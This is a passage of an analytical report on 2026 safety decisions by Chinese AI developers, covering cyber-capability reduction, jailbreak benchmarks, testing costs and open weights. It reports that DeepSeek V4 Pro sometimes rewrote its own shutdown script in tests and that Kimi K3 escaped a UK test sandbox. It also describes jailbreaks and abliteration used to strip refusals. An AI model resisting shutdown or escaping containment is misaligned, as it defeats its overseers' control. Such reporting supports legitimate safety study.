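Z.ai's security review clause may also have a commercial purpose. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large model-hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Such a clause lets a developer bargain with cloud companies that might otherwise undercut its own service. A security review whose terms Z.ai sets alone would give it similar leverage. The safety explanation would look much stronger if Z.ai published its review criteria and they covered filters and abuse monitoring.

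### Moonshot makes its model worse at hacking

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It planned to publish the weights by November 4. The company removed cybersecurity data from the training texts and from the environments in which the model practises tasks. In an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the reduction, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which retells the Reuters report.

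This reduces risk, but only modestly. K3.1 Pro fails about twice as often as the unreduced version, but it still outperforms Moonshot's previous model. An attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries with K3.1 Pro would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96), more often than one try with the unreduced version. The actual figure would be lower, because a model that lacks a skill will keep failing the tasks that need it.

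Removing training data should last longer than trained refusals. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the model probably retains whatever the base had learned about hacking, and someone else could build on it. Maier also stresses that Moonshot described all this in a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders could not check the figures until the weights came out.

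Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of deliberate choice among the five developers. Moonshot had both scores, so it knew it was giving up a high cyber score, two months after Z.ai had advertised one. The startup had signed neither of the big safety pledges, but it evidently had the skill and resources to do this.

Moonshot's stated policy may explain why it hadn't done the same for K3. The company says it aims to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber ability, so it would need to hold back only once it caught up with the frontier. K3 was still well behind in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 didn't manage to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

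K3 may have been weak at exploits by accident. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's filters partly limited K3's hacking ability, and Moonshot would have had to decide on its own safeguards only when its training began to produce a model better at hacking.

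### Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent restricted cybersecurity training data for Hy4 to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent announced the model on November 4 and promised to release the weights and a system card focused on cybersecurity and biological safety within days. The 81-page card includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company.

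The system card doesn't make Hy4 safer by itself, and it came late for people already using the preview, which Tencent (2026) had published openly on August 28, more than two months before it promised the card. But if the next Hy model has a weakness that the card describes, Tencent can't plausibly claim it didn't know. Tencent also had a commercial reason to be careful, because Hy4 is its first model that can operate a computer's graphical interface, and Tencent's office software gives the model access to customers' emails and documents. This is a stronger reason to prevent hijacking than to limit what the model knows about attacking strangers, so it explains only part of what Tencent did.

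DeepSeek's assessment of V4 Pro, by contrast, only reported risk. Concordia AI published it in November, but the version it tested had been available since at least August, when Z.ai compared it with GLM-5.3. For about three months, people could use the model without knowing that it sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script in tests. Still, DeepSeek paid for findings it couldn't veto, which a company that preferred not to know would be unlikely to do. The problem is probably not unique to DeepSeek. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing.

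Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Closing a model reduces the risk of misuse more reliably than any other measure described here. But it is also the weakest evidence of a new concern for safety, because Alibaba sells access to its models through its cloud business and can earn more from a model that customers can't run elsewhere. A commenter in the forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out* wrote in June that two of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 models were already closed. A forum comment is a poor source, but if this one is correct, Alibaba was keeping strong models closed before most of the year's safety announcements.

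### What could have caused the changes

The order of events rules out some causes and weakens others.

| Date in 2026 | Possible cause | Developer's action |
|---|---|---|
| June | US restricts access to Anthropic's strongest models | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights |
| July | CAISI tests GLM-5.2, then Kimi K3 with UK AISI; Beijing considers limits on open models | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
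| Early August | Reports of Kimi K3 escaping a test environment and of an automated attack on Taiwan | |
| August 14 | Z.ai measures a jump in GLM-5.3's cyber abilities | Z.ai delays the weights |
| August 28 | | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights; Tencent releases the Hy4 preview |
| September 14 | Governance Framework 3.0 | |
| Mid-October | China proposes export controls on some AI hacking tools | |
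| October 24 | | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced cyber abilities |
| November | | Tencent launches Hy4; Concordia AI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Z.ai's stock-market listing can't explain why it treated GLM-5.3 differently from GLM-5.2. *GLM-5* notes that the company was already public when it released GLM-5, which preceded both models, so it had shareholders to consider both times.

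Demand from overseas customers is a more plausible cause, since Western businesses that build on a Chinese model will want some evidence that it is secure. But these businesses mainly want protection against hijacking and leaked data, whereas Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering mostly address harm their models could do to other people. Z.ai's licence even adds a hurdle for the big cloud companies, through which many Western businesses would prefer to use a Chinese model.

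Foreign governments may have had more influence. By mid-August, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A developer that wants to keep foreign users has good reason to look responsible before any rules arrive. CAISI's July report also detailed what GLM-5.2 would do, in time for the August review. However, Z.ai attributed the delay to its model's rising ability, not to the American tests.

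OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 exploited a misconfiguration to escape a British cybersecurity test environment and reach the internet, but lists no actual harm. In the same week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. These events made the danger easier to picture, but they can't have prompted much of the work on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai must have nearly finished by then. The break-in at Hugging Face showed a benefit as well as a danger, because GLM-5.2 helped the investigators. Z.ai appealed to this defensive use when it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield".

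Beijing's published signals came too late to explain Z.ai's delay, because Governance Framework 3.0 appeared a month after the announcement. But in July officials were considering limits on foreign access to open models, and Z.ai may have wanted to show that such limits were unnecessary.

The timing fits much better for Moonshot. About a week before it introduced K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning the export of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. A developer might reasonably worry that publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking would fall under such rules. Filtering the data, training the model and testing it probably took more than a week, so Moonshot likely started before the proposal became public. But it could have heard about the proposal earlier, as companies often do when a government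 drafts rules for their industry.

Growing capability is the best-supported explanation for Z.ai's changes, and it also fits Moonshot's stated policy. Outside pressure probably mattered too, because five companies made changes within about four months and are unlikely to have all discovered the danger independently in that time. But their models were also improving at about the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that governments pushed them all to act.

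### What fast change says about motive

The changes were quick compared with those in 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without safeguard results, then delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights 59 days later. Moonshot went from K3 to a model with reduced cyber abilities in 100 days. In 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1 about seven months after R1, and V3.1 was still easy to jailbreak.

This speed is strong evidence against one version of the ignorance explanation, that the companies didn't know how to do better. Waiting two weeks takes no research. Filtering data takes some skill, but Moonshot managed it within one product cycle. The companies may not be able to fix every weakness as quickly, though. Nobody has shown that Z.ai made GLM-5.3's refusals hard to remove, and a company can filter hacking data out of a model's training without knowing how to make the model accept being shut down.

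It is plausible that Moonshot had the know-how all along and only its priorities changed, since it could have tried the same filtering on K3. But a company can know how to reduce a danger without knowing that its model is dangerous. Z.ai's remark about cyber ability growing faster than expected suggests that it had learned something new about its own model. A developer that had never tested a model for a certain danger would also change quickly after its first bad result.

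It is also possible that neither the companies' knowledge nor their priorities changed much. Z.ai may always have intended to review any model that came close to the frontier at writing exploits. If so, GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, didn't qualify for review, while GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, did. The same policy would explain both the open release in June and the delay in August. Moonshot says it aims for a policy of this kind. This would still be a choice, made by developers who think weaker models add little risk, but it would be more defensible than ignoring a known danger to save time. This explanation is less convincing for biology, where GLM-5.2 already gave detailed answers to sensitive questions.

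The dates of the companies' internal tests would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. Z.ai's model card includes GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score but not the date of the test. If Z.ai knew about the 24.4% score before it released GLM-5.2, it had considered the danger and judged it acceptable. If it first ran the test in August for comparison, it released GLM-5.2 without knowing the danger. For Moonshot, it would help to know when the company decided to filter the data. A decision in July would suggest that the British and American tests prompted it, while a decision in October would suggest that the export rules did.

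It would also help to know whether Z.ai keeps reviewing its models when the delay puts it at a disadvantage. Z.ai's priorities have probably changed if it still holds back its next weights for review after a rival releases a stronger model without delay. If it drops the review as soon as the delay loses it customers, it was probably responding to a few months of bad publicity about AI hacking. One review that led Z.ai to cancel or change a release would be better evidence of changed priorities than several that ended on schedule.

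Most of the changes dealt with hacking, perhaps partly because developers already measure hacking ability. Companies run CyberGym to show that their models are good at security work, and Z.ai put its score near the top of its model card. Developers therefore learn about the hacking risk from tests they run for marketing. Ordinary customers don't choose a model for its ability to help grow a pathogen, so a developer learns about that risk only if it deliberately checks for it. Tencent's attention to biological safety is the main sign so far that a Chinese developer has begun to do so.

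## Whether cost, computing power or open weights explain the gap

Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of them publish their weights. Either fact could lead to weak safeguards even at a company that knows the dangers and cares about them. Comparing developers is a good way to test these explanations, because a disadvantage they all share can't explain why some companies' models resist jailbreaks far better than others'.

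### What Liang says DeepSeek can't afford

The best case that DeepSeek lacks the means for stronger safeguards comes from Liang Wenfeng's remarks at its 2026 investor meeting, although he was explaining a gap in ability and didn't mention safety. In an unconfirmed transcript translated by The Low Down, he says DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality data labelling as American companies. Developers need labelling, in which people write or grade example answers, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests as well as to code. Liang says expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, whether or not DeepSeek outsources it, so the company labels the cheaper data first and has half of its core researchers work on labelling.

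Later in the meeting, an investor asked whether the new funding would change this. Liang said money had little to do with it, because DeepSeek already had enough to expand labelling as fast as it could. He said the constraint was time. American labs had started earlier, with more money and more chips, while Chinese companies had been working on the problem for only about six months. He expected them to handle it fairly well within a year.

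The two answers are compatible if DeepSeek fell behind because it lacked money and can't catch up immediately because it needs time. But that explanation would hold only until DeepSeek has had enough time. If its safeguards are weak because it lacks labels, they should be noticeably stronger by about the middle of 2027.

DeepSeek also chooses what to label. Liang wanted a coding agent before agents for medicine or finance, so his researchers probably spend more time on code than on dangerous biology questions. Even before R1, the company had twenty people who could write safety tests, so it isn't short of them.

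China's chip shortage is severe. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. The shortage affects Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, which all still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power to spare than Alibaba, which has a large cloud business.

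### The price of testing and the price of repair

Finding out that a safeguard fails costs much less than fixing it. If a developer sends its model 10,000 test prompts, and each prompt and its answer total 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the test uses 20 million tokens.

UK AISI reports that a 100-million-token run in its hacking tests cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at advertised prices. A fifth of each amount is about $0.24, $9 and $17, respectively.

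A real refusal test would cost more per token because most of its text is new, while an agent rereads the same text many times and providers usually bill repeated text at a discount. Another model would also have to grade the answers. But even at fifty times these prices, the test would cost about $12 for DeepSeek's model and $460 for Z.ai's.

Finding a jailbreak to test with can also take little effort. Struppek and colleagues estimate that one of their attacks on V4-Pro took about 15 minutes of work, because someone had already posted the jailbreak, meant for DeepSeek's V3.2, on social media. The attack worked every time through DeepSeek's own service. Without a jailbreak, V4-Pro refused every dangerous request in the study, including those about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had therefore already done the more expensive work of training the model to refuse such requests.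 Either it didn't spend 15 minutes checking whether an old jailbreak defeated that training, or it checked and released the model anyway.

Expert red-teaming is far more expensive. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work itself. These are one blogger's guesses, based on American salaries, but they give a sense of scale.

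$25 million would have been nearly a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which was $105 million according to CAISI. But Z.ai went public in January 2026, and its market value had risen to about $65 billion by mid-July. In September it raised 33.5 billion yuan, or about $5 billion, and $25 million is 0.5% of that. A lack of money might excuse having no biology experts in 2025, but it is a much weaker excuse for GLM-5.2, which came out five months after the listing.

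A filter's cost grows with use because it has to run on every exchange. DeepSeek keeps the cost down by having a second model review only exchanges that contain a suspicious keyword. If keywords flagged 5% of exchanges, and each review took as much computing power as the original answer, the reviews would add 5% to the computing bill. Reviewing every exchange would double the bill. A company short of chips would then have to serve fewer customers, so it has a reason to filter sparingly. But the filter's cost can't explain weak safeguards in downloaded copies, which never had the filter.

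Retraining a model to refuse more reliably falls somewhere in between. China Unicom's researchers retrained R1 within months of its release. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced another version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports Huawei's claim that the model blocks nearly all common threats, though Huawei was judging its own work. Huawei is also much richer than a startup, but both teams started from weights that DeepSeek had published, so DeepSeek could have done the same.

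A lack of money or chips can excuse a sparse filter, slow progress against determined attackers, and a startup's lack of expert red-teaming before the big funding rounds of 2026, but not releasing a model without trying well-known jailbreaks on it, or withholding test results.

### Why a developer might not bother to harden an open model

A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the user can remove its trained refusals with a little further training. The user can also remove them through abliteration, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it.

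Training for another purpose can also leave a model with weak refusals. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues tested more than 120 models at a research institute in Qatar for *aiXamine* (2026). Meta's own version of a small Llama 3.1 model scored 96.6 out of 100 for safety alignment, which measures how well a model handles harmful requests. A version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 73.4.

A developer might reasonably see little point in spending weeks training a model to refuse harmful requests if a stranger can remove those refusals in an afternoon. It might also think that whoever deploys the model should make it safe. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do.

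But many people use open models without handling the weights themselves. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers pay to use models that other companies host. Customers can't edit the hosted copy, so its trained refusals still apply, and they may be the only protection if the host adds no filter. Strengthening those refusals would stop many people who have only a chat window and a jailbreak from the internet, though not a skilled attacker.

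### What gpt-oss shows

If open weights explained the gap, OpenAI's gpt-oss models should be about as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with a pooled 8% for American models, of which there were at most four. If gpt-oss was one of them and each model had equal weight, it can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none.

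Hartford nevertheless calls the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He makes uncensored models, so he probably knows how to jailbreak one, but he gives no figures.

Deniz and colleagues tested models with three kinds of jailbreak: manipulative instructions, requests written in code or cipher, and prompts that an attacking model keeps rewriting. They also measured how readily each model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. A higher score is better in both columns.

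| Model | Developer | Weights | Resistance to jailbreaks | Answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Open | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma4-31B | Google | Open | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | Closed | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 51.8 | 91.5 |
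| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | Open | 47.8 | 94.0 |

Open weights explain very little of the gap. OpenAI's open model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than GPT-5, and Google's open model did slightly better than Gemini 3. The developer's nationality also explains little, since a Chinese open model ranked first. DeepSeek's R1 did badly, but so did GPT-4o, a closed American model from 2024. Part of R1's weakness may therefore reflect its age.

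Qwen's near-perfect score may overstate how well it resists attacks, because the attacks are public and Alibaba could have trained the model on them. They also don't include attacks spread over a long conversation, which worked 86% of the time when Chang and colleagues tried them on an older Qwen model. The order reverses on safety alignment, where R1 scored 97.4 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6.

The last column of the table supports the view that some developers put helpfulness first. The models that resisted jailbreaks best mostly refused more harmless requests, which Deniz and colleagues call a safety tax. R1, GPT-4o and Llama answered nearly all the harmless requests and were easy to jailbreak. A developer that disliked needless refusals, as DeepSeek did when it scored models in its own tests, could easily end up with a model like these. GPT-5 did fairly well on both measures, so the tax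 can be reduced, though OpenAI had more money than most developers to spend on reducing it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that a developer can make an open model hard to jailbreak, but OpenAI is wealthy, and a poorer developer might not have been able to do the same. To find out, we need to compare Chinese companies with each other.

### Differences between Chinese companies

Moonshot and DeepSeek are the most useful pair to compare because both are startups with open models and limited computing power, and both answer to the same regulator. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran well-known safety benchmarks on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra and a Claude model. Kimi scored almost the same as Claude, while Nemotron averaged 93.6 and DeepSeek 78.9. Kimi, Claude and Nemotron each refused at least 96% of HarmBench's requests, and the ready-made jailbreaks in another benchmark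 didn't work on any of the three.

Chinese law, the chip shortage and open weights apply to both DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they can't easily explain why Moonshot's Kimi did so much better. Moonshot may have got some of its refusals with little effort if it trained K2.6 partly on Claude's answers, as a US official says it did with Kimi K3. But DeepSeek could also have trained its model on examples of good refusals.

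Despite Moonshot's good scores elsewhere, Kimi K3's safeguards allowed exploit development when UK AISI and CAISI tested the model. A company can do well on common benchmarks and still have weak safeguards in areas that few people test.

The ranking also depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model. No Chinese developer is best at everything, as we would expect if each company decides for itself what to test and fix.

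Alibaba's results make computing power a less convincing explanation. The 4-billion-parameter version of its Qwen3.5, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 98.6 for resistance to jailbreaks in Deniz and colleagues' tests, almost as high as versions many times its size. A model evidently doesn't need to be huge to resist jailbreaks. However, Alibaba has more chips than the startups, which may have helped it train Qwen3.5, and it may have used a larger model to train the small one.

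The difference can be just as large between models from the same company. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, jailbreaks worked 9.6% of the time on DeepSeek's standard V3.2 and 45.3% of the time on V3.2-Speciale. Both variants were subject to the same law, equally open and developed with the same access to chips, but DeepSeek trained them differently.

Companies also differ in what they disclose, and the richest haven't disclosed the most. DeepSeek published its long safety report on R1 about fourteen months before Tencent released its system card for Hy4. Moonshot published hacking scores for K3.1 Pro with and without the reduction in the model's cyber ability. Alibaba, which has far greater resources than either startup, got a D- from the Future of Life Institute, the same grade as Z.ai. The startups may disclose more because a detailed paper brings them attention and credibility, which Alibaba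 and Tencent need less. But with so few companies, one more good system card from a large company could reverse the pattern.

Much still depends on each company, even after accounting for the law, chips and open weights. Each company decides whether to try old jailbreaks on a new model, which subjects its experts label, whether every variant gets the same refusal training, and which results to publish. Some companies may make these decisions badly because they don't know what the tests would find.

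### Whether releasing the weights is the real choice

Some people will object that all these comparisons are about the wrong decision. They would argue that the decision to publish the weights matters more than anything the developer did beforehand, because someone will remove the refusals however well the developer trained them. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing weights "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous abilities.

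This is largely right about skilled attackers. CAISI says its own jailbreak tests measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts, and therefore understate what people could do by changing the weights.

But a company can publish its weights for reasons unrelated to safety. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, yet the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competition, because the success of other open models pushed developers to follow. Baidu could have changed its policy for that reason without considering how people might misuse Ernie.

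Publishing a model's weights is therefore always a choice, but a developer knowingly accepts the danger only once it has seen how the model behaves without a filter. DeepSeek had seen this by September 2025, when its report on R1 came out, so its later open releases were informed choices in a way that R1's release may not have been.

Publishing a model's weights also does not determine how weak its safeguards will be. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and still trained it to resist most jailbreaks. A developer that considers refusals pointless on an open model can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking data for K3.1 Pro. It can also keep its most dangerous model closed.
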